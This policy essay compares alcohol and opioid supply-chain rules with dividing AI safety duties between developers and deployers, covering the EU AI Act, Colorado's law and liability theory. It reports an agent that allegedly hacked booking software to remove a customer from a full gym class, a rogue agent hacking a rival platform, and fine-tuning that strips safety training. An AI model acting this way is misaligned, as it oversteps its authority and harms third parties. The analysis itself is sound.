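# Splitting AI Safety Duties Between Developers and Deployers: Lessons From Alcohol and Drug Control

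## The parties who make, sell and use alcohol, drugs and AI models

Alcohol, prescription drugs and AI models all reach the public through a chain of firms, and governments assign safety duties to particular parties along it. A distiller has to meet standards for what goes into the bottle, a bar has to turn away children, and a driver has to stay sober. Many countries have had rules like these for generations, and researchers have measured the effects of many of them. Most AI laws are new, and several important ones have not yet taken effect.

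A developer is the organisation that trains an AI model, and a deployer is the organisation that uses a model or offers it to others in a product. Lawmakers in Brussels and in American state capitals are deciding how to divide safety duties between them. Experience with alcohol and drug control is useful here only to the extent that the harms are similar. Some risk is use-dependent, meaning that it varies mainly with who uses the product, for what purpose and in what setting. Drinking a whisky before a long drive, for example, is much riskier than drinking the same whisky after dinner. Other risk is intrinsic, meaning that it comes from the product's own properties and remains under careful use, or arises even without a customer. For example, methanol in a badly made spirit can blind even a careful drinker.

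People disagree about how much of the risk from AI is intrinsic to the model. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, compares a model to an electric motor, whose safety depends on the machine it drives. The comparison works well for a biased hiring tool but less well for a model that acts in ways none of its users intended.

### Three chains

Most US states separate alcohol producers, wholesalers and retailers. A whisky distiller knows what is in the bottle and can change its strength, purity, label and advertising, but does not know who will drink it. The wholesaler knows how much each bar and shop orders and can refuse an unlicensed buyer, but does not see their sales to customers. The bar is the first party to meet the drinker. Its staff can check identity cards, count drinks, notice slurred speech and stop serving, but they may not know what the customer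 drank earlier or whether the customer has a car outside. The drinker knows both at the start of the evening, but each drink weakens the judgement needed to decide whether to drive. A pedestrian whom the drinker hits on the way home had no knowledge of these events or control over them.

More parties handle a prescription opioid. The manufacturer holds the trial data on addiction and overdose, chooses the dose, can make a tablet harder to crush, and decides how to promote the drug to doctors. The distributor supplies many pharmacies, so it can see when one in a small town is buying far more tablets than the town could need, and it can hold the shipment. The prescriber examines the patient and decides whether to prescribe an opioid and how many tablets to give. The pharmacist doesn't see the examination but can spot a forged prescription or a doctor whose patients all receive the same high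 dose. The patient can lock the tablets away, share them or sell them. The third party may be a teenager who finds leftover tablets in a bathroom cabinet.

In the opioid supply chain, distributors have some of the most useful knowledge. A careful pharmacist may miss a suspicious total because no single prescription reveals it, while a distributor can easily see it in its order book. Opioids are also riskier in themselves than the motor comparison suggests, since a patient who follows the instructions exactly can become dependent.

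Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose language model, a software firm turns it into a tool for ranking job applications, and a retailer buys the tool. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study from Queen Mary University of London, describes what each party in such a chain knows. The developer knows the model's limitations and how it tends to fail, but not how other firms will use it. The developer can change the model's training, the tests and which requests the model refuses. The host, usually a cloud company, runs the model on its computers. It can see how much each account uses and can suspend an account, but it may not know what the work is for.

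The software firm in this example is a downstream developer, meaning that it modifies someone else's model or builds a product on it before it reaches users. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes the usual methods: fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller body of data, and scaffolding, which is software around the model that gives it tools or a sequence of steps to follow. Such a firm knows its own industry far better than the original developer does. It can also add risk, even by accident, by making the model more capable or damaging its safeguards. For instance, fine-tuning could override the original developer's training to refuse advice on acquiring chemical weapons.

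Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a firm can fine-tune a model without knowing how its makers built it, and that the makers need not know that the firm will fine-tune it, or why.

The retailer, as the deployer, decides which vacancies the tool will cover and whether a person checks the rankings, and it can stop using the tool at any time. Its recruiter, the user, sees each ranking and can ignore it, while the applicant ranked last has never used the tool.

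Reed and colleagues conclude that nobody in the supply chain has complete information about the risks. Firms keep what they know about risks confidential for commercial reasons, do not realise that they have created a risk, or build parts that are harmless until someone combines them. Opioids and alcohol pose a similar problem in combination, because both slow breathing and together they can kill at doses that a person might survive separately. The researchers propose keeping the regulated business that uses the AI primarily responsible, while giving its suppliers duties that match what they know and control. Microsoft, one of those suppliers, funded the research.

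### Where AI breaks the pattern

American alcohol law has long restricted distillers' ownership of bars. In AI, the same company is often both developer and deployer. OpenAI, for example, trains its GPT models and also runs ChatGPT. When a rule splits duties between developer and deployer, both sets of duties then fall on one firm, which observes its customers far more closely than any distiller does.

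Even so, a company that both develops and deploys a model can still fail to foresee problems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in the company's office. The model sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked. Months later, with better models and a second AI agent supervising, results in that office improved considerably. When the same system moved to the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. This is one anecdote and the sums were trivial, but the company that knew the model best had already tested it on the same task, and a new set of customers was enough to undo the improvement.

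Unlike spirits, an AI model can be copied for almost nothing, and a flaw in the model is present in every copy. A bad batch of spirits is limited to a certain number of bottles, and the distiller can recall those that nobody has drunk. But where customers use the model over the internet, the developer can repair it after the sale or quickly cut off one dangerous customer, which no distiller can do.

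A developer that releases an open-weight model can't recall it, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run or alter the model without the developer. This is closer to publishing a liquor recipe and handing out stills than to selling a bottle. Williams and colleagues expect modifications to be more dangerous when the original model is highly capable or its weights are public.

An AI agent, a system that acts with little supervision, also differs from whisky because it makes decisions. Reed and colleagues separate the goal, which the human user sets, from the means, which the agent chooses, sometimes with help from other AI systems that it recruits. They cite a July 2026 report in *The Times* about a rogue agent that hacked a rival platform by itself. It is awkward to compare the user to a drunk driver, because a user who chooses a harmless goal can still set off this kind of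 harm.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. It sets out three main roles. A model provider puts a general-purpose AI model on the market under its own name, whether for payment or free. A system provider does the same with an AI system, a finished product such as the ranking tool. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The same label can refer to different companies, depending on the author. Reed and colleagues, for example, use "deployer" only for the firm in the middle that adapts the model.

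Model providers must document their models and pass information to the firms that build on them. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations belongs to this class. Providers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless their models pose systemic risk. These duties began in August 2025. The AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models, took on its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026, a date that this summer's amendments did not change (ComplexDiscovery, 2026).

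Most of the substantive duties on system providers and deployers apply only to "high-risk" systems. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its maker intends it for one of eight listed areas. These include education, the administration of justice and employment, so the software firm would have to manage the ranking tool's risks, test its accuracy, design it so that people can oversee it, and complete a formal assessment before sale. The retailer would have to follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the tool, keep its logs and warn the provider of serious problems.

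Neither firm has to do this yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including the ranking tool, and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. The Act's transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For now, therefore, the Act puts a heavier burden on the company that trains a large model than on the companies that decide how to use it.

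Firms can move between roles. According to the European Commission's online summary of the relevant provision, *Article 25* (2026), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If the retailer used an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants instead of going through the software firm, it would probably become a provider and take on all of a provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider would no longer be the provider of the altered system, but it would still owe the new provider information and technical help unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that the AI Office was still drafting guidelines on these provisions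 in June. CERRE sees a risk that, until the guidelines exist, companies with no high-risk business will have to support customers who have one.

A different test governs changes to the general-purpose model itself. Under Commission guidelines of July 2025, a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a model provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Very few firms will come near that threshold. Williams and colleagues reported in March 2025 that the AI Office expected the rules to cover very few downstream developers. But removing a model's safeguards takes little computing power. Williams and colleagues list an experiment in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. A firm could do the same today and stay far below the threshold.

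### Who pays in the EU when someone is hurt

The AI Act aims to prevent harm. Compensation for harm comes under the revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024 to replace the 1985 directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products put on the market after that date. Liability is strict, meaning the maker owes compensation for harm from a defective product whether or not it took reasonable care. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them.

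The new directive counts software, including AI, as a product. A firm that makes a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and a model inside another firm's software looks very much like a component. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and puts it on the market is treated as its maker. When several firms are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any one of them and leave the firms to divide the cost among themselves.

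Two of the directive's provisions suit AI rather well. First, a manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect arose after the sale, but not if the cause was software, an update or a missing update that was still within its control. A developer that still controls a hosted model therefore remains liable for such defects. Second, where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect or the causal link, which helps a claimant who cannot find out what happened within the supply chain. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. It compensates only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, so the rejected job applicant, whose complaint is discrimination, would have to sue under another law.

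### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act targeted that sort of discrimination by placing a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems. In May 2026, before the act took effect, the state replaced it with a law that mostly imposes a duty to inform. The new law drops the duty of care, along with the compulsory impact assessments and risk-management programmes, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026).

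Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences decisions about a person's job, housing, credit, schooling, insurance, health care or public benefits. A developer must give deployers a statement of the system's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of training data, the known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review, and must tell them about material updates. The deployer must notify people before it uses the system. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must describe the system's role. On request, it must also show people how to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, offer review by a human with authority to overrule the decision.

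Responsibility under the law depends mostly on intended use. A firm that deliberately modifies a general system to make such decisions becomes a developer. The company that trained the underlying model is not a developer if the software firm built the model into the ranking tool without that company's actual knowledge. The law does not cover ordinary chatbots if their terms of use forbid using them for these decisions and nobody markets, configures or intends them for that purpose. A frontier developer, one that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its time, can therefore avoid being covered by the law largely through its contracts and advertising.

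When an applicant sues under the state's existing discrimination laws, the court divides responsibility between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault, and the developer is liable only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. The statute also voids contract terms that would shift a firm's liability for its own discriminatory conduct onto the other party. This protects small deployers, which might otherwise have to accept such terms from large suppliers.

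Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new disclosure duties and, until 2030, must usually allow 60 days to fix a violation before acting. The duties take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay them, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave the same date on 20 November. The detailed rules have meanwhile been changing, and an August draft would extend duties to "midstream developers", according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). The attorney general's office has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise does not bind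 the office later. Colorado has a separate law on chatbots, and other states have laws on frontier developers.

### How researchers measure such rules

No government assigns drinking ages at random, so much of the evidence on alcohol and drug laws comes from two substitutes for an experiment.

One method, which economists call difference-in-differences, compares the change in places that pass a law with the change in places that don't. For example, if road deaths among young people fall from 20 to 15 per 100,000 in a state that raises its drinking age, and from 18 to 16 in neighbouring states that don't, the law's estimated effect is the difference between the two declines, or 3 fewer deaths per 100,000. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the law, and researchers usually check whether they did so in earlier years. The estimate can be wrong if a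 state passes several laws at once, or if it acts after an unusually bad year, when deaths would have fallen anyway. It can also be wrong if people drive across the border to drink, because the law then affects the comparison states too. Many older studies also compare states that adopted a law late with states that adopted it early, which distorts the estimate when the law's effect grows over time.

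The other design, regression discontinuity, compares people just below and just above an age limit. An American aged 20 years and 11 months is much like one aged 21 years and 1 month, except that the older one can legally buy a drink. Researchers plot an outcome such as deaths against age in months, fit one line to the points below 21 and another to the points above, and measure the gap between the lines at 21. The gap is the estimated effect of legal access, provided that nothing else changes abruptly at that age. Birthday celebrations can distort the estimate, so researchers often allow for them separately. The comparison is hard to manipulate because nobody can choose their date of birth. However, it only describes people close to 21, and if 20-year-olds already get drink from older friends, the gap will understate what the age limit would achieve with better enforcement.

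Either design could in principle test a law on AI, but both would work much better for some laws than others. A Colorado rule for employers changes what happens in Colorado, so employers in Utah can serve as the comparison. But a developer tends to release one model everywhere. If a Colorado law led it to make that model safer, users in Utah would get the safer model on the same day, and comparing the two states would show no effect.

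## How to decide who should carry a safety duty

Two tests help separate use-dependent risk from intrinsic risk. The first is to keep the product fixed and vary the use. If the harm from the same drink depends heavily on who drinks it or in what setting, the risk is use-dependent. The second is to keep the use fixed and vary the product. If two people drink the same amount in the same way and only one falls ill, because of what was in that person's bottle, the risk is intrinsic.

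American lawyers drew a similar line in 1965 in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law on civil wrongs that courts consult but need not follow. Its section 402A makes sellers strictly liable for defective products that are "unreasonably dangerous" to the people who use them. According to comment i, an official note to the section, whisky is unreasonably dangerous if it contains a dangerous amount of fusel oil, a mixture of heavier alcohols that forms during fermentation, but good whisky isn't unreasonably dangerous merely because it makes some people drunk and is especially dangerous to alcoholics.

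The two tests agree on these cases, because drunkenness depends on how much someone drinks, while fusel oil poisoning results from a contaminated product. But the drafters reached their answer for a different reason. Under comment i, a product is unreasonably dangerous only if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect, and every buyer knows whisky makes people drunk. A seller can therefore escape liability for a danger because it is familiar, even when it comes from the product itself. The drafters treated good tobacco the same way, and cigarette makers relied on the comment in court for decades.

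American courts have since moved closer to the test of varying the product. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the next Restatement, in 1998, kept the buyer's expectations as the standard only for manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its intended design. Someone who claims that the design itself is defective must identify a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the product's risks while keeping its benefits. Most courts have not gone that far, but they do weigh a design's risks against its usefulness. A bottle of whisky contaminated with fusel oil is easy to condemn under either standard, but it is much harder to name an alternative design for good whisky.

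Some risks are both use-dependent and intrinsic, however. Someone who drinks a bottle of wine every evening for twenty years runs a serious risk of liver disease, even if they always drink at home and never drive afterwards. Nothing is wrong with the wine, and the drinker is using it as the maker intended. The risk is use-dependent because a glass a week would have done much less harm. It is also intrinsic because the alcohol causes the damage, and the same habit with alcohol-free wine would not have harmed the liver. Addiction makes the two kinds of risk even harder to separate. The first test treats use as the drinker's choice, but alcohol can change how much a person wants to drink, so the product partly determines how people use it.

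Chatbots may raise the same difficulty. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after forming an intense emotional bond with a Character.AI chatbot. Garcia alleged that the chatbot's humanlike design and lack of safeguards contributed to his death. If a design draws people into long, intimate conversations, the length of those conversations is only partly the user's choice.

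Even when a risk is intrinsic to a product, the maker may be unable to remove it. A winemaker can sell weaker wine, but cannot make alcoholic wine that is harmless to the liver.

### The full fitness class

A 2026 incident in Australia shows how the tests apply to an AI agent. A man wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full, and told his agent to get him one. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed another customer.

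Suppose first that the agent stays the same and the request changes. If the man had asked for a class with free places, the agent would presumably have booked him in and nobody would have complained. So the harm depended partly on how the agent was used, but this use was ordinary. People often ask receptionists to squeeze them into full classes, and the receptionist says no or offers the waiting list.

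A different agent, given the same request, could have reported that the class was full and harmed nobody. So if the allegation is true, the risk came largely from the agent's own behaviour, even though a customer's request set it off. In drink-driving, by contrast, the customer both starts the chain of events and does the dangerous thing.

Several parties might have prevented the incident. The user could have told the agent not to break any rules, though few people would think to add that to a request for a gym class. The developer could have trained and tested its model on tasks that have no legitimate solution. If another firm deployed the agent, that firm could have restricted what the agent did on other companies' websites. The booking company could perhaps have fixed the weakness in its system. Sorting the risk into a category narrows this list, but a lawmaker still has to choose among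 the remaining parties.

### The cheapest cost avoider

One way to choose is to compare costs. Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the total of what accidents cost and what it costs to avoid them. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, later worked out mathematically how different liability rules affect this total. Their approach favours placing liability on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent a given harm at the lowest cost. The argument has four premises:

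1. The aim is the lowest total cost of harm and precautions, not the lowest harm at any price.
2. A firm takes a precaution if it costs less than the liability it saves.
3. One party can reduce the risk more cheaply than the others, and a court or legislature can tell which.
4. That party would really have to pay if the harm occurred.

If all of these are true, making that party pay for the harm gives it a reason to take the precautions that are worth their cost and to skip the rest.

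Many people find it hard to accept that blame plays no part in this argument. The online post *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* replies to a reader who thought it absurd to make manufacturers responsible for misuse. The post's writer once agreed, but came to think that liability should fall on whoever can most cheaply prevent the problem. That is often the designer, because some users will always be careless, even when the law forbids it.

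Sharkey finds the same reasoning in *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), a US Supreme Court case about ships' turbines. The manufacturer supplied turbines without asbestos, and others later added parts that contained it. The court held that the manufacturer could still have a duty to warn, partly because it was often better placed than the parts makers to know the dangers of the finished machine. Sharkey suggests that, by analogy, the developer of an image generator might have to warn or add safeguards once it learns that people are fine-tuning the model on child sexual abuse material. The analogy is imperfect because the court limited the duty to products that require the dangerous part, and no image generator requires that kind of fine-tuning.

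### An invented example

In this invented example, a deployer uses a developer's model that has a 4% chance each year of causing $10m of harm to someone outside both firms, so the expected harm is $400,000 a year. Each firm could take one precaution. The deployer could run a check that costs $50,000 a year, and the developer could build a safeguard that costs $150,000 a year.

In Case A, the deployer's check would cut the risk to 1%, while the developer's safeguard would cut it only to 3%. The check costs $50,000 and prevents $300,000 of expected harm, so it is clearly worth having, but the safeguard is not, because it costs $150,000 and prevents only $100,000. An example might be a tool for ranking job applicants, where a person who knows the vacancy can easily spot a strange result.

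In Case B, by contrast, the deployer's check would lower the risk only to 3.9%, saving $10,000, while the developer's safeguard would lower it to 1%, saving $300,000. This might happen when the model's failures look normal from outside until the damage is done.

| Who pays for the harm | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer, careful or not | The deployer runs the check | Nobody acts, because the check costs more than it saves |
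| The developer, careful or not | Nobody acts, because the safeguard costs more than it saves | The developer builds the safeguard |
| Whichever firm failed to take reasonable care | The deployer runs the check | The developer builds the safeguard |

The first two rows show strict liability, and each produces the worthwhile precaution in only one case. The last row shows negligence. Many American judges and scholars treat a firm as negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it prevented. In Case A, a deployer that skipped the check would face expected liability of $400,000, all of which it could avoid by paying $50,000 for the check.

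Negligence looks better in the table because the court is assumed to know every number. A real court has to work out afterwards what each precaution would have cost and how much harm it would have prevented. Under strict liability, a court that has picked the right party can skip this work because the firm does the calculation itself. Strict liability also makes a careful deployer pay for the harm its precautions don't prevent, such as harm from the 1% risk that remains after the check in Case A. Under negligence, the injured person bears that loss.

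Sometimes both the developer and its customers need to act. Suppose that the developer in Case A has ten customers like this one, and that its safeguard removes a quarter of the risk that remains after a customer's check. Each customer should still run the check, but the safeguard is now worth building too, because it would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75% for all ten, saving $250,000 a year in total at a cost of $150,000. If only one side is strictly liable, the other has no reason to act. Negligence can give both sides a reason. So can strict liability for one side, if the court reduces what that side owes when the other has been careless. Because a developer pays for a safeguard once and every customer benefits, safeguards in the model tend to become better value as the customer base grows.

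Contracts can also undo a lawmaker's choice. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient arrangement whichever of them the law makes liable. *Liability regimes for AI* (Erdil, 2024) applies this to guns. If shops had to pay for shootings, they could require each buyer to have insurance, and insurers would charge risky buyers more or turn them away. In Case A, a liable developer could pay the deployer to run the check, or make it a condition of access to the model. Running the check would cost $50,000 and save $300,000, so both could gain from a deal.

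Bargaining is hardest when the victims are strangers or there are many parties. The customer who allegedly lost a place in the fitness class had no contract with the agent's developer. In Case B, ten liable deployers could split the cost of the developer's safeguard at $15,000 each, but each would prefer to let the other nine pay. A powerful firm may also use a contract to shift liability to another party without anyone taking the precaution, which is one reason Colorado's new law voids some such terms.

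### When the liable party can't pay

The fourth premise fails when the harm is much larger than the liable party's wealth. In Case C, which is also invented, the harm is $10bn, the annual risk is again 4%, and the developer has assets of $2bn. A safeguard costing $100m a year would cut the risk to 1%, saving society an expected $300m a year (3% of $10bn), which is three times its cost.

The developer saves less because it can pay at most $2bn, however much harm it causes. The safeguard therefore cuts its expected bill by only 3% of $2bn, or $60m. That is less than the safeguard's $100m cost, so the developer goes without it. Lawyers call such a party judgment-proof, meaning its assets are too small to pay for the harm it may cause, so liability deters it too little.

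Negligence does slightly better here. A developer that built the safeguard would have taken reasonable care and would owe nothing, so it would save the full $80m it otherwise expected to pay. That is still less than the safeguard's $100m cost. Building it would be worthwhile only for a firm with assets above about $3.3bn under strict liability, or $2.5bn under negligence.

The largest AI developers have far more money than that, but the same thing happens to them at a higher level of harm. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a system that kills one million people. US agencies commonly value a prevented death at more than $10m when they assess regulations, which puts that harm above $10 trillion. A company already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to care whether the harm doubles. In the worst case, human extinction, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit.

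Users and small deployers become judgment-proof at much lower levels of harm. Erdil points out that most school shooters could never compensate their victims, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter them. Compulsory insurance would help with people who obey the law, but not with someone who steals a gun. A gun shop that is not liable for shootings has no reason to protect its guns better than another shop protects its laptops. AI developers face a similar choice about how well to protect model weights from theft.

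Weil has one of several proposals for making up the shortfall. Courts would impose punitive damages, a payment on top of ordinary compensation, when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have become a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the risk of the catastrophe as well as for the harm.

In Case C, a disaster would leave $8bn unpaid. Suppose ten near misses occur for every disaster, and the safeguard reduces both by the same proportion. Adding $800m to the damages in each near miss would raise the developer's expected bill to the full $400m a year, and the developer would then gain by building the safeguard. With only three near misses for every disaster, the court would have to add $2.7bn to each, which the developer does not have. Weil accepts this limit and says that if near misses are rare, government may need to approve models in advance, as it does medicines.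 Even after a near miss, the court has to estimate the size of a catastrophe that didn't happen.

Another possibility is to collect the money before a disaster. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government scheme that would cover developers against such catastrophes and charge them fees according to their risk. The scheme would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers themselves, using a scoring method designed to reward honest answers. If the fee in Case C equalled the expected harm, it would fall from $400m to $100m once the developer built the safeguard. The developer would save the full $300m in fees without anyone having to collect $10bn after a disaster, but only if the experts could estimate the risk with some accuracy.

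A proposal on the legal website Lawfare would instead make frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them could not cover. It is modelled on the American associations through which insurers pay a failed competitor's claims. In Case C, if the developer built the safeguard, its rivals would save $240m a year, so they would have good reason to press for it or even pay for it. This works only if the rivals can find out what the developer is doing. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) adds that the scheme could provide coverage on top of commercial insurance, if insurers ever offer it for such catastrophes.

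### Who should be liable for AI

Weil would make frontier developers strictly liable, as American law already does with people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. Blasting and keeping tigers are legally "abnormally dangerous" because they are uncommon and can cause great harm even when people are careful. Weil thinks negligence covers too little. After a road accident, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk or the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, a developer that runs the usual tests before releasing a model would probably not be liable if someone got round its safeguards and ran an enormous scam, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards might not hold.

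Developers know more than courts or regulators about what might make a model safer, and Weil wants them to act on that knowledge even when it goes beyond the industry's best practice. Weil argues that the same reasoning would not make gun makers liable for murders, because nobody can make a gun that works for defending a home but not for murder, whereas AI developers are already building safeguards against misuse. This distinction is fair for hosted models, but open-weight models are more like guns because users can often remove their safeguards.

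In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ramakrishnan prefers negligence as the foundation for liability. Under a general rule of strict liability, a developer would have to pay if its model taught programming so well that a beginner learned enough to rob a digital wallet. It would also have to pay if a university carelessly fine-tuned the model to diagnose rare diseases. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would accept this, because the developer of a general-purpose model would have to foresee, and insure against, an enormous range of uses and modifications.

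The deeper disagreement is about benefits that developers can't charge for. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a medical chatbot each year earns its developer $1m, gives the public another $5m in better health, and causes $2m of harm through mistakes that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Society gains $4m a year from the chatbot, but a strictly liable developer would lose $1m a year and withdraw it. Under negligence, the developer would keep offering the chatbot, and the patients it harmed would receive no compensation.

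Weil and Shavell would keep strict liability and subsidise activities that benefit others. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the model's answers. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused an answer about medicine doses would still make its model refuse too many such questions, however large its grant. The subsidy would have to reward particular kinds of answer, and no legislature is likely to create one that detailed. This seems a strong argument against strict liability for ordinary advice. It is weaker against liability for an agent that hacks a booking system, since nobody benefits much from letting agents do that.

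Ramakrishnan defends negligence law but would change it in two ways. The law generally gives no remedy for purely financial or emotional harm, so in the United States a person who lost a gym place to an AI agent might have no claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan would therefore require developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. The article also proposes a "behavioral malfunction" rule, which would let a person injured by a model that clearly malfunctioned bring the case before a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. Both changes might well apply to the alleged hack.

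Another reform would treat AI models as products and apply the rules on defective goods. But Ramakrishnan notes that those rules depend on a commercial sale or distribution, so they would not cover a model that causes harm while the developer is using it internally or after someone steals it. Negligence claims do not require a commercial sale or distribution.

Sharkey, who favours the product approach, argues that lawsuits force companies to investigate their products' risks, as they have with medicines. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from looking for unfamiliar risks and disclosing what they find, because the findings could be used as evidence against them. Both effects are plausible, but drug companies must submit trial results to a regulator before they can sell a drug, and American AI developers have no equivalent general duty. Ramakrishnan concludes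 that liability is not enough without regulation in advance. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) had already rejected an earlier version of that view, in which liability mainly filled gaps until regulation arrived.

In *Whodunit?* (2026), Stephen Pearson, then a law student at Arizona State University, proposes that users should not be liable for what an AI system does if they were merely careless. They would lose this protection if they were reckless, had expertise in AI, had already seen the same model do something similar, or had deliberately chosen a tool obviously designed to be dangerous. The man in Australia would probably have been protected unless he had known that the agent had done this before.

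Under Pearson's proposal, liability for careless use passes to the developer, or to the company that brings the model to market if that is a different firm. Pearson considers this company the cheapest cost avoider because it can teach its customers how to use the technology. This is reasonable for harms like Case A, such as a lawyer citing court cases that a chatbot made up. It is much less convincing in Case B, because no tutorial would have told the user that asking for a gym class might lead to hacking. Pearson would also let a company remove its users' protection by making them take a tutorial when they sign up, but users could end up clicking through it without reading. Unlike Weil's proposal, Pearson's would not make companies liable for malicious use.

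The post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes treating whatever an AI does as an act of the company deploying it. For example, if Google ran the Chinese model Kimi on its own computers, Google would be liable for Kimi's actions. Victims would know whom to sue, but a deployer would have to pay for harm caused by flaws in a model it had not trained and might not be able to fix.

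Under Erdil's analysis, no single party should carry liability in every case. The analysis implies that users can carry it for small harms they can pay for, while very large harms call for a party with more money and some control over who gets the product. It is uncertain how much liability American judges will impose. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if judges regard AI as socially useful. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Axios that frontier developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that hosts and deployers may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

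### Five questions to ask of any rule

No single liability rule works in all three invented cases, and real laws on alcohol, drugs or AI do not come with the numbers that those cases supply. Five questions help show which case a law most resembles.

1. Does a customer's act trigger the harm? If so, a seller or deployer may have a chance to step in first, which is the idea behind dram shop laws that make bars liable for serving drunk customers. If not, a duty on the seller or user achieves nothing. Some AI models have caused harm during testing, when they had no customers at all.

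2. Can the duty-holder see a warning sign? A bartender can hear slurred speech. A deployer can notice a strange ranking of job applicants, but may see nothing unusual in a model that fails only in rare circumstances. A developer that has released an open-weight model usually can't see how anyone is using it.

3. Can the duty-holder refuse the customer or change the product? A warning is of little use to someone who can't act on it. The developer of a hosted model can do both, while a small firm that buys access to the model can stop using it but usually can't repair it.

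4. Is one failure survivable, so that lawmakers can correct the rules? Drunk drivers kill people in many separate crashes, and a legislature can count the deaths, change the law and count again. Liability also relies on repeated failures, because each judgment warns other firms. If a single failure could bankrupt the company or kill the people who would have sued it, the duty has to apply before the harm.

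5. Can blocked users go elsewhere? Displacement, the move of blocked users to another product or supplier, can cancel much of a rule's benefit. Suppose that a developer's safeguards turn away 80 people who want help with a crime, and 60 of them get the same help from an open-weight model. The safeguards have then stopped at most 20 of them. If the substitute is more dangerous than the original, as bootleg spirits can be, the rule may do more harm than good.

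## Licences and taxes for producers and sellers

A licence is permission that a government can refuse, grant on conditions or take away. Registration is weaker, because it only tells the government that a firm exists. A licence can also influence a judgment-proof firm, meaning one that can't pay damages, such as a bar with no savings, because the bar has to close if it loses its licence.

Governments can license a producer, a seller or a single product. An American distillery needs a federal permit to make whisky and, in most cases, federal approval for each label. A bar needs a licence from its state or city. Regulators can withdraw one label without stopping the distillery from selling its other whiskies, and can close one bar without closing others. Similarly, pharmacies need licences and each new drug needs its own approval. Companies that handle opioids also need a federal registration,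 which the government can refuse.

### The three-tier system

Before Prohibition, American brewers owned or financed many saloons and pushed them to sell as much beer as possible. To stop this, most states set up a three-tier system when Prohibition ended in 1933. Under it, producers, wholesalers and retailers generally can't own one another.

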